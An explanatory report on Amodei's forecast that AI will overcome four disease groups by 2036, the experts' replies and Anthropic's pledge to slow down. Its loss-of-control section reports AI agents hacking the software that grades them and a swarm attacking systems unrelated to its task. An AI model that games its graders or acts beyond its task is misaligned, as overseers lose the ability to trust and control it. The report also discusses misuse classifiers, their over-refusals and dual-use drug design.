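A psychiatrist diagnoses depression by asking about nine symptoms, including low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep and thoughts of death. Under the standard American criteria, a patient needs at least five of them for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. These rules allow 227 combinations of symptoms, and two people with depression may share only one symptom. They may well have different things wrong with their brains, but doctors have no blood test or scan to distinguish them.

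Psychiatrists also disagree with one another about diagnoses. Researchers tested the current American diagnostic manual before its publication in 2013 by having two clinicians separately interview the same patient. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.28 for major depression and 0.46 for schizophrenia. A drug that worked perfectly for a quarter of people with depression could look mediocre in a trial, because researchers wouldn't know which patients to enrol.

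Most psychiatric drugs derive from chance discoveries in the 1950s and act on the same few chemical messengers. The most important exception for schizophrenia is a combination of xanomeline and trospium, which the FDA approved in 2024. Earlier schizophrenia drugs block dopamine, while xanomeline acts on different receptors. In a five-week trial with 252 patients, symptom scores fell by 21.2 points on the combination and 11.6 on placebo, on a scale from 30 to 210. This was a useful improvement, but most patients still had serious symptoms. A later trial, which added the drug to patients' existing treatment, narrowly missed its goal.

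Xanomeline's history is a warning that drug development can be slow. Eli Lilly tested the drug for Alzheimer's in the 1990s and noticed that it reduced hallucinations and delusions, but it upset patients' stomachs too much to be useful. Adding trospium, an old bladder drug that blocks xanomeline's effects outside the brain, solved this problem, but approval came more than 25 years after the first evidence. An AI that had read the literature might have suggested the combination much sooner, since both drugs already existed. That possibility, and the fact that many psychiatric trials last only weeks, are probably the best reasons to hope for quick progress in psychiatry.

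A cure would mean different things for different mental illnesses. Some people with a phobia already recover after a few hours of therapy in which they gradually face what they fear. Treatment for schizophrenia usually aims to control the illness, and a cure would mean that a patient stayed well without drugs. Prevention would require doctors to predict who will fall ill, which they can rarely do. Amodei wrote in his essay that most mental illness could probably be cured, but added that he was not an expert in psychiatric disease. The main unknown is what goes wrong in the brain, which is a more basic gap than in the other three diseases. Geneticists have linked hundreds of stretches of DNA to schizophrenia and depression, but each has only a tiny effect.

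Suicide rates are a poor measure of progress against mental illness. Most people with a mental illness never attempt suicide, and the rate also depends on guns, alcohol, unemployment and isolation. It was 13.2 per 100,000 in 1950 and 13.7 in 2024, so a century of that trend would leave it almost unchanged. Disability is a better measure. The Global Burden of Disease study, which combines how many people have each disorder with how badly it affects them, found that the age-adjusted burden of mental disorders fell by less than 1 per cent between 1990 and 2019. A century at that rate would reduce it by about 3 per cent.

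That figure could mislead badly, because a field that has barely progressed has no established pace to multiply by ten. A single discovery about the cause of depression could outweigh all the progress since 1990. AI might also help without any new drug. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults. After eight weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51 per cent among those who used it, far more than among people on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison, because people who receive any attention often improve. Still, most people with depression worldwide get no adequate treatment, so even a moderately effective chatbot could reduce a lot of suffering. But the burden of mental illness could also rise for social reasons unrelated to medicine.

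### Which of the four could change most by 2036

Halving deaths or disability in ten years, a fair test of a large change, would require a fall of 6.7 per cent a year. Heart disease looks like the most plausible candidate. Among women, deaths from ischaemic heart disease fell by 5.3 per cent a year between 1999 and 2011, a pace that would cut them by 42 per cent in a decade. Scientists know the main cause, and drugs already act on it. Regulators also accept lower LDL cholesterol as evidence of benefit, so companies can sometimes get a drug approved before showing that it prevents heart attacks. AI would mostly need to help with heart failure and with getting treatment to more people.

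The death rate from cancer would have to fall more than four times as fast as it does now, but the rates for lung cancer and melanoma have fallen at fairly close to that pace for several years. Repeating that in dozens of other cancers at once would be difficult, especially in those that doctors usually find late, such as pancreatic cancer. Halving cancer deaths therefore seems possible with very capable AI, but ending cancer by 2036 does not, because new cases are still rising and even a perfect preventive drug would not remove tumours that have already started to grow.

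Alzheimer's ranks third because its biology is easier to measure than that of mental illness, and amyloid at least gives researchers a target. The main obstacle is time. A new preventive that entered human trials in 2028 would need several years of testing in healthy people, and most of those it protected would not have fallen ill until after 2036 even without it. The best chance of a large change is that an antibody already in use works much better when people take it early.

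Mental illness ranks last, but that ranking is less certain than the others. A depression drug can show its effect in six weeks, so progress on mental illness could quickly overtake progress on Alzheimer's if AI found an important disease mechanism. But researchers would first have to work out which patients have the same illness, and that may require brain data nobody has collected.

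## What scientists, drug makers and commentators replied

Almost every scientist and drug maker who replied publicly, including several who expect a lot from AI, rejected the deadline in Amodei's roadshow video. The Nasdaq speech drew far less comment. No named scientist or drug company executive appears to have responded to it by early December 2026, and Open Magazine's article about it quotes no outside expert. The closest to a reply came from Singh, the journalist who asked how much of the lost time Anthropic could save. The objections therefore directly address the claim that four groups of diseases will be relics by 2036, but only indirectly address the forecast of a tenfold speed-up.

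### The statements people were answering

Most of the replies appeared on the social network X between 10 and 12 November. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces many of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, chose posts that supported his own view, so his collection is not a representative sample of expert opinion.

Two posts set off much of the discussion. One, with 2.45 million views, paraphrased Amodei as predicting that the four diseases "will be cured". In the other, the health reporter Meg Tirrell quoted his exact words and asked people in biology what they thought. The paraphrase changes the claim a little, since a vaccine against Alzheimer's could eventually make the disease a relic without curing anyone who already had it, but none of the main objections depends on that difference.

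One widely repeated reply was to a different claim from Amodei's. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex, which makes the cystic fibrosis pill, told The Wall Street Journal "That's complete BS". Ramesh explains that Leiden was referring to claims that AI could cure 90 per cent of human diseases within seven years. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, presents the quote as a verdict on technology leaders' projections in general, including Amodei's.

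Leiden's evidence is still relevant. Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 drug compounds, and none had independently produced a working drug. That is discouraging, especially since Vertex had good reason to want them to succeed. But producing a drug independently is a demanding test, and Amodei's Nasdaq forecast was about AI working with people.

### Missing data and unknown biology

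Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the outcome Amodei predicted would be amazing but was "not likely". He said biology was largely unmapped and expected steady, incremental progress. Lilly sells donanemab, one of the two antibodies that slow Alzheimer's, so Ricks might not welcome a prediction that the disease will soon be gone. But Lilly also works with Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, and Ricks said he was excited about AI in his industry.

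Rich Law, another critic Marcus quotes, said that data exist for less than 1 per cent of biology. Nobody knows how much biology there is to measure, so the figure is best read as "very little". Law expected AI to deliver a few better drugs slightly faster.

Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, published in August, explains that cancer has no equivalent of the protein collection that AlphaFold learned from. Researchers can take a sample from a tumour that has stopped responding to a drug, but measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so they can't watch the same cells evolve. Old laboratory records don't supply the missing data either. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe writes that there are piles of data, but nobody knows how to clean them up, or even whether they can.

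Some of the missing data would take longer than a decade to collect, even if AI designed the studies perfectly, because the animals would still need time to age. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives. Two American studies of whether eating less extends the lives of rhesus monkeys began in the late 1980s. They published survival results in 2009 and 2012, with opposite conclusions.

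Amodei has a partial answer to this, because the AI he describes directs new experiments as well as analysing old ones. Kimmel doubts that robots will soon be able to carry them out. Industrial robots repeat fixed movements well, but laboratory work, such as handling a wriggling mouse pup, requires constant small adjustments. People could do that work under an AI's direction, but then the number of trained people would limit the pace. *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (刘, 2026) cites a source at XtalPi, a Chinese company that combines AI with its own laboratories, who said that AI developers lack both private experimental data and the means to test their predictions. The source, whose company sells such partnerships, concluded that these developers need partners with laboratories.

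The objection is strongest against the video, because missing data make it very unlikely that all four groups of diseases will be overcome by a fixed date, especially mental illness, where researchers don't know what to measure. The speech's forecast could still come true despite large gaps if progress elsewhere was fast enough.

### The wait for proof in patients

Ricks considered randomised trials in people the slowest part of the work, and several others made the same point. Rod Wong, a doctor who describes himself as an AI bull, expected development times to get a lot shorter, but he listed steps that companies aren't allowed to skip, including mouse experiments, manufacturing and meetings with the FDA. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company developing targeted cancer treatments, said a drug entering trials today would reach patients in the 2030s.

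According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* went further in December, reporting that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing and calling the cures impossible within Amodei's time frame. Seven years of testing doesn't rule them out by itself, because a drug that entered trials by the end of 2028 could still arrive just before November 2036, even with a ten-month review. Kirchuk's "2030s" also allows for that. But nearly all drugs fail, so for the video's prediction to come true, the first or second generation of AI-designed drugs would have to succeed in dozens of different illnesses, with almost no time to learn from the failures.

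Better drugs may still take years to test. In his June essay on policy, Amodei asked regulators to prepare for many treatments that "work really well out of the blue". Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, replies in Transformer that improving the odds that a drug works doesn't make it faster to prove that it does. A trial that measures whether patients stay free of cancer for five years has to follow them for five years. Teslo and Amodei both want better surrogate endpoints. Transformer describes the problem as circular, because AI could help to validate new endpoints, but only by learning from trials that run at today's pace.

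Researchers can partly escape this circularity by learning from trials that have already finished. In April 2024 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 12 to 0 to accept a sensitive test for leftover myeloma cells as grounds for accelerated approval. Two research teams had pooled data from earlier trials and shown that patients without detectable cells later did better. An AI that could do the same for other diseases might save years. But myeloma researchers had plenty of trials to pool, and Alzheimer's researchers have no comparable stock of successful trials.

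### Whether the goal is attainable at all

Eric Topol, a cardiologist who has written widely in favour of medical AI, called curing all these diseases in ten years impossible, though he said he wished it would come true and was very optimistic about what AI would do for health. According to Constantin (2026) in *Can AI cure cancer?*, the former German health minister Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and epidemiologist, gave the same verdict. Constantin's account of his reply mentions cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness but not heart disease. The omission may just be shorthand, but heart disease is also where a large fall in deaths looks most plausible among the four.

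Marcus objected that cancer is more than one disease, which is a problem however clever the AI is. Transformer counts over 200. Kirchuk offered a more modest goal that he considered realistic, turning advanced cancer into a chronic illness that people live with, as they do with HIV. Doctors took 13 years to get from the discovery of HIV in 1983 to the drug combinations that made it manageable, and they were fighting one virus. The video's prediction would be wrong even if most cancers became similarly manageable by 2036, though that would be a historic achievement.

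Part of the disagreement is over words. The Argument, an American magazine, points out that "curing cancer" could mean ruling out any relapse, or giving patients the same five-year survival as everyone else. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses the phrase to mean AI tools gradually producing better treatments. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told the publication Transformer that AI will not cure cancer, but will "absolutely" be critical to how people cure all disease.

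Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She wrote that she would wait longer for a cure if that let society develop AI more carefully. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who lost a parent to cancer, argues that the case for superintelligence as a cancer cure does not hold up, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*. She believes AI could still revolutionize medicine if people build it the right way. Her employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so she has an institutional stake as well as a personal one.

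### The comparison with Elizabeth Holmes

Marcus wrote that Amodei's promises would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush, and several others drew the same comparison. The virologist Angela Rasmussen posted a parody of Holmes's claim about testing for every disease with a drop of blood. Holmes founded Theranos, a company that said its machine could run a full range of medical tests on a few drops from a fingertip. The machine handled only about a dozen kinds of test, and Theranos secretly ran the rest on other manufacturers' equipment. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

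The journalist Charlotte Alter asked why only Holmes is a fraud if she said that Theranos "can" test blood and Amodei says that AI "can" cure cancer, both meaning that it may be possible one day. Her premise misstates both claims. Holmes said her machine already worked, and patients received results from it. Amodei said the diseases "will be" relics, which is a stronger claim than "can", but one about a future that nobody can check yet.

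But a forecast can also be fraudulent. Holmes told investors that Theranos would bring in more than $100 million in 2014. Its revenue that year was little more than $100,000. A forecast is dishonest if the speaker doesn't believe it or misstates the facts it depends on.

Amodei does fairly well on both counts. He published much the same forecast in 2024, two years before he had shares to sell to the public. Anthropic also acknowledged in October that most of its drug work had not reached patients, and nobody has shown that it faked a result. Investors could also read a softer forecast in a letter from the seven founders, first published with the original filing. Constantin quotes the letter as saying that AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach".

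The video's weakest point is that Amodei omits a major condition from his own earlier account, that the decade starts only when powerful AI arrives. The omission makes the pitch misleading, but it is far less serious than hiding a machine that doesn't work.

The biotech executive Rami Elghandour said that using Amodei's forecast in an IPO pitch reeked "of desperation", TechSpot reports. Anthropic sold its shares above the price range it had first announced, so desperation seems unlikely, and ordinary salesmanship explains the claim just as well. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology at Playground Global, told Transformer that companies taking millions or billions on a promise to cure all disease could be "poisoning the well" for everyone else if the cures don't come.

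### Supporters and what they have at stake

The most confident supporters of Amodei's forecast run technology companies. People who develop drugs with AI tend to expect large gains without endorsing his deadline.

| Person | What they expect | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | New drugs in months or weeks instead of ten years; perhaps an "end of disease" within a decade | Founded Isomorphic Labs, which raised $5 billion in November |
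| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Significant progress in health and biology within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI sells AI for drug research and bought a company in the field in October |
| Elon Musk | AI will cure cancer, with no date given | Controls a rival AI developer |
| Rene Haas, Arm | AI may help to defeat cancer within the lifetime of people now alive | Arm designs processors used in AI data centres |
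| Chris Boshoff, Pfizer | Twice as many promising drugs successfully tested in late-stage trials | Pfizer sells drugs and has its own AI model |

Hassabis has the best scientific credentials, having shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. He argues that AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, which would have taken laboratories impractically long, so AI may speed up other slow steps too. He also told an audience at the Indian Institute of Science that structures are only one part of making a medicine, and that researchers still have to establish that a compound works, has suitable properties and doesn't cause harm.

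Ramesh reports that Amodei was talking about the time to develop a drug, while Shrivastav reports that he was talking about drug discovery. Discovering a drug in weeks is conceivable if the target is well understood, but developing one that quickly would mean almost no human testing, since even the unusually quick hepatitis C trials took months. Isomorphic Labs had not started a human trial by December, according to Newsroom America.

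Brockman's forecast has the advantage of a deadline as early as November 2027, but "significant" progress is vague enough that he could probably claim success. He has also told the story of a man who treated his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine developed with ChatGPT's help. The Argument explains that ChatGPT helped the owner find the right people and techniques but did not make the vaccine. One dog can't show that a treatment works, but the case suggests that AI can give amateurs access to expertise few of them had before.

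Mion reported stronger evidence in September, when Claude found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. If biologists can turn it into a practical tool, it would be the kind of discovery Amodei's argument depends on.

Haas's forecast, which 凤凰网 reports alongside Amodei's, is much weaker than it sounds, because "within our lifetime" could mean the 2070s. Boshoff's is the most concrete. He said Pfizer uses AI "for everything", including summarizing thousands of safety reports from 140 countries, but he described the change as gradual and said AI would not solve the problem in a day. If Pfizer doubled its late-stage successes, patients would get more new medicines, but not ten times as many.

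Drug makers are also paying for the technology. 刘 and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026) report that nine of the ten largest are Anthropic customers. 刘 adds that each had spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. For companies that spend billions a year on research, this is a sign that they find Claude useful, but not that they expect it to end cancer. They have good reason to look for savings. 刘 cites a Deloitte estimate that the average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $2.23 billion in 2024 to $2.67 billion in 2025.

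### Surveys and earlier deadlines

The replies on X can't show what most experts think, because people who felt strongly were the most likely to post. Redacción Médica's *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026) attributed the rejection to "the scientific community", but no one appears to have published a survey of doctors or biologists about either of Amodei's claims.

The closest survey is of AI researchers. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 of them and asked some how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 20 per cent within two years of that point and 80 per cent within thirty. Progress can average ten times the old pace over the first decade only if the speed-up comes early or later goes well beyond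 tenfold, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to Amodei's forecast.

These researchers took a tenfold speed-up seriously, but most did not expect it quickly. They were imagining AI at least as capable as the AI Amodei describes. But they answered before ChatGPT came out, and they were not experts in medicine, where trials may hold progress back more than in other fields.

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 84 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44 per cent of American adults. The survey did not ask how fast medicine would advance, so nearly all of Amodei's critics on X could have agreed with the experts.

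Earlier deadlines give another reason for doubt. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the US National Cancer Institute, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. The age-adjusted death rate fell by about a sixth in that time. In 2012 the US government adopted a plan to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's by 2025, but by then doctors had only two antibodies that modestly slowed it. Both were goals more than predictions, and setting them may have helped to raise money for research. Amodei would reply that nobody had powerful AI in 2003 or 2012. That is fair, but it makes the condition missing from the video even more important.

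### The August concession and the wording of the speech

On 15 August, three months before the video, Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He said that talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché that most people thought deceptive, and that what would work was "actually curing cancer". Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) describes the posts as a response to claims that his own warnings had fed public hostility to AI. He rejected those claims and blamed the hostility on a much older distrust of corporations.

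Webull's *Elon Musk Says ‘AI Will Do It’* quotes Musk's entire reply in its title. Others doubted that cures would be enough. According to Constantin's (2026) *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, an OpenAI employee pointed out that drug companies deliver medical advances all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses. She thought people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying and who ends up with the power. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that the only way forward was to make AI widely available.

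The August posts make the video harder to excuse as a slip. Amodei knew that most people would find a promise to cure cancer deceptive, and he made a bigger one anyway while selling shares. He does not appear to have replied directly to the video's critics. In the Nasdaq speech, a week after most of the criticism, he dropped the fixed deadline, described the results as early and conceded that trials would still take time. The criticism may have changed his views, or at least what he was willing to say in public.

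But Amodei had expressed all of that caution before. His 2024 essay made the timeline depend on powerful AI, as EconoTimes noted. He had since dropped that condition, restored it and dropped it again before anyone had criticised the video. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic seems to have explained why the speech was milder.

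## The risks he named and the promise to slow down

At Nasdaq, Amodei named the dangers of misuse by individuals or states, economic disruption and loss of control. These dangers come from the same abilities his medical forecast relies on. An AI that can design a drug, do a scientist's job and work unsupervised for weeks could also help design a weapon, put the scientist out of work or take actions nobody asked it to take.

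### Misuse, and why biology is the hardest case

Few people both want to kill thousands of strangers and know how. In his January essay, Amodei argued that AI could change this by giving an angry amateur the knowledge of a trained virologist and help at every step. A government could use similar help to attack another country's computers or to watch its own citizens.

The evidence is strongest for computer attacks. In two sets of tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that biological risks could soon follow. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI. One signatory cited the CyberGym and ExploitGym tests.

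Biological knowledge that helps people can often be used to harm them. To design an antidote to a toxin, as Claude did with its binders against scorpion neurotoxins, a scientist needs to know how the toxin attaches to the body's cells, and someone else could use that information to design a worse toxin. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, showed how little may separate the two uses. Their drug design software normally penalised molecules that were likely to be poisonous. When they reversed that setting, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents. Nobody made any of them, and making one is much harder than designing it.

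The difficulty of laboratory work slows medicine down, but it also helps protect people from biological weapons. If AI learns to teach practical laboratory skills, or to direct robots that have them, medical research will speed up and that protection will weaken. An attacker could also skip Phase 3 trials, the slowest part of drug development, because a weapon doesn't have to be safe. The biological dangers of powerful AI could therefore arrive years before most of the cures.

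Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations with Claude and block those that look like work on biological or chemical weapons. It introduced them for its strongest model in May 2025. In January 2026 it described a version that uses less computing power, quickly checks every conversation and closely examines only the suspicious ones. Anthropic said this version refused about one in 2,000 ordinary requests.

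The rate among biologists could be much higher than that average. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned dangerous microbes or toxins, and all the mistaken refusals occurred in those conversations, the classifiers would block half of them. A vaccine researcher might reasonably decide that Claude was useless for the kind of work Amodei wants to speed up. Anthropic can exempt users it has vetted, but a large drug company will probably find it easier to pass the vetting than a small laboratory in a poor country.

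By the end of November, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its misuse classifiers improved. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the models already on sale stayed available. The pause applies to all kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, so by itself it provides little evidence of how well the biology safeguards work.

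### Economic disruption

Amodei worried in the January essay that AI is learning many kinds of mental work at once, and very quickly. When machines destroyed jobs in the past, most of the workers, or at least their children, eventually found others. But an accountant who loses an office job to AI may find that it can also do the job she would have retrained for. In 2025 he had warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

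Programming is an early test of whether AI will replace jobs. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that AI had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. AI can clearly take over a large part of a well-paid job, but that doesn't mean the job will disappear. Anthropic still had enough technical staff in November to move more than 100 of them to safety work.

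Economic disruption could also keep people from benefiting from medical progress. About half of Americans get health insurance through an employer, so someone who lost a job to AI might also lose access to treatments AI helped develop. Faster growth could pay for wider coverage, but governments would have to choose to spend the money on it.

### Loss of control

Developers train AI partly by rewarding good results, and they can't fully check what a system has learned to aim for. An agent meant to solve a problem may learn that it can score higher by breaking into the software that grades its work. This is mostly a nuisance as long as people can see it and switch the agent off, but it becomes dangerous when many agents work together faster than anyone can follow and are able to copy themselves or hide their actions.

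Part of this happened in 2026. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the software grading it. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was minimal. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

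The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue the wrong goal together. Amodei's forecast of much greater damage is his own judgement, and whether it comes true depends partly on how much defenders' AI improves in the meantime.

He also worried about speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought much of the speedup came from AI's help. This feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI, is called recursive self-improvement. It could bring the medical progress Amodei forecast sooner, but it would also leave less time to check whether each new model is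 safe.

### The pledge and the six-week delay

Amodei told the Nasdaq audience that Anthropic would take the time it considered necessary to keep its systems safe and under human control, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure".

Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

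The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, even though six weeks seems like a meaningful concession in a race where, according to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues. Rojas quotes Amodei as admitting that smaller-scale work will make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The six-week and two-to-three-day figures don't necessarily conflict, because the next Claude model could arrive weeks late without delaying dangerous AI by nearly as much.

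Another of Anthropic's new rules may matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice as AI research became automated would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges, but even the longest delay is short compared with the years of uncertainty about when Amodei's medical decade will begin.

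The promise to slow down is also weaker than it may sound. Huamani reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei told CNBC that AI's help with its own development was like being able to drive at 200 miles an hour after driving at 60. He said pacing meant driving at 90 and using the rest of the capacity to build the model properly. In this comparison, a company that keeps its promise still goes 50% faster than before.

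Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the shares had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before. On the day Amodei published the essay, they rose 15.9 per cent to close at $106.45. Other news may have helped, but the share price evidently gave Anthropic no reason to regret the announcement. The pledge will be harder to keep when a delay drives away customers or lowers the share price.

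### The lives a delay costs and the lives it might save

If AI will save millions of lives, delaying it means that some people will die whom it would have saved. Amodei knows this from his own family. But a delay might save far more people if moving too fast could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose that treatments which depend on powerful AI will eventually prevent *L* deaths a year, and that delaying the AI by *T* years delays them all by the same time. Suppose also that the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δ*p*, and that the catastrophe would kill *N* people. On average, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

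Δ*p* × *N* > *L* × *T*

The table sets *L* at 10 million, about a sixth of the world's annual deaths. It gives the smallest reduction in risk, in percentage points, that would justify each delay.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Six-week delay | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.12 | 1 | 10 |
| 8.3 billion (everyone) | 0.014 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

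On these assumptions, a one-year delay would lead to 10 million additional deaths. To offset them, the delay would have to cut the probability of the catastrophe from 20 per cent to 19.88 per cent if it would kill everyone, or to 10 per cent if it would kill 100 million people.

The starting figure of 20 per cent is close to Amodei's own view, according to Roger Dearnaley's comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong. Dearnaley says Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at around 15 to 25 per cent, though "doom" needn't mean that everyone dies. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If one year halved a 20 per cent chance of extinction, it would save 830 million lives on average, 83 times as many as would be lost to the delay.

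The result therefore depends mostly on how much a delay reduces the risk. Tripling the number of lives that AI medicine would save only triples the figures in the table, but nobody knows whether a year of delay would lower the risk by ten percentage points, a hundredth of a point or not at all. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

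A delay could even increase the risk if only one company slowed down. Dearnaley imagines an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60 per cent if a rival does. On those numbers, Anthropic would raise the risk by 20 percentage points if it stopped and let a rival take the lead. Amodei makes a similar argument about countries. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

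Amodei also believes that Anthropic makes rivals more careful by setting an example, which he calls a "race to the top", but he concedes that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the example isn't worth the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and because Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place.

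Lifland thinks a much longer slowdown is necessary, lasting many years, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. By the table's figures, a ten-year delay would lead to 100 million deaths. It would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1.2 percentage points, but it would also delay the medical progress Amodei forecasts by about ten years.

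Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argued the opposite at a conference in September. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice as "Run as fast as you can." That advice is sound if slowing down adds almost no safety. Huang also has a commercial interest in speed, because Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI development depends.

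The table probably overstates the harm a delay would do. Doctors and scientists could still use existing models, and specialised tools for biology could keep improving. New treatments also tend to save older people, while a catastrophe would kill children too, so counting years of life instead of lives would further strengthen the case for delay.

But this kind of arithmetic can justify almost anything. Once extinction is possible, a tiny and unmeasurable reduction in its probability outweighs the deaths of millions of patients who are certain to die. A patient with advanced cancer could fairly ask for better evidence than that. The calculation is most useful for judging particular delays. A six-week delay would result in at most about 1.2 million additional deaths, or between about 55,000 and 82,000 if Lifland is right that it really amounts to two or three days. Such a delay is justified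 only if it produces real improvements in security or alignment, which depends on what Anthropic's staff do with the time.

### Whether Anthropic can keep the promise

Anthropic has financial reasons not to slow down. EconoTimes reports that it had committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure and had earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the third quarter's rate of $17 billion, those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that quarter-on-quarter revenue growth had already slowed, from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Anthropic needs new products to sell to meet its commitments, and new shareholders will expect them.

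An Anthropic researcher resigned in September and criticised the company's safety practices, Huamani reports. In February 2026 the company also dropped an earlier, similar promise, made in its 2023 safety policy, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that the world might be less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so goes against its own interests.

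On LessWrong, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether the six-week delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time refining them anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Dearnaley pointed out that moving researchers from capabilities to safety is costly whatever happens to the schedule.

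Amodei is under political pressure from critics who find him too cautious about AI and from others who find him not cautious enough. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused him of taking an alarmist approach to AI before the share sale. On the day of the listing, protesters outside Nasdaq called for a freeze on AI.

Anthropic's answer to these doubts is partly legal. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This gives the directors a defence if they give up profit for safety, but does not require them to do so. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

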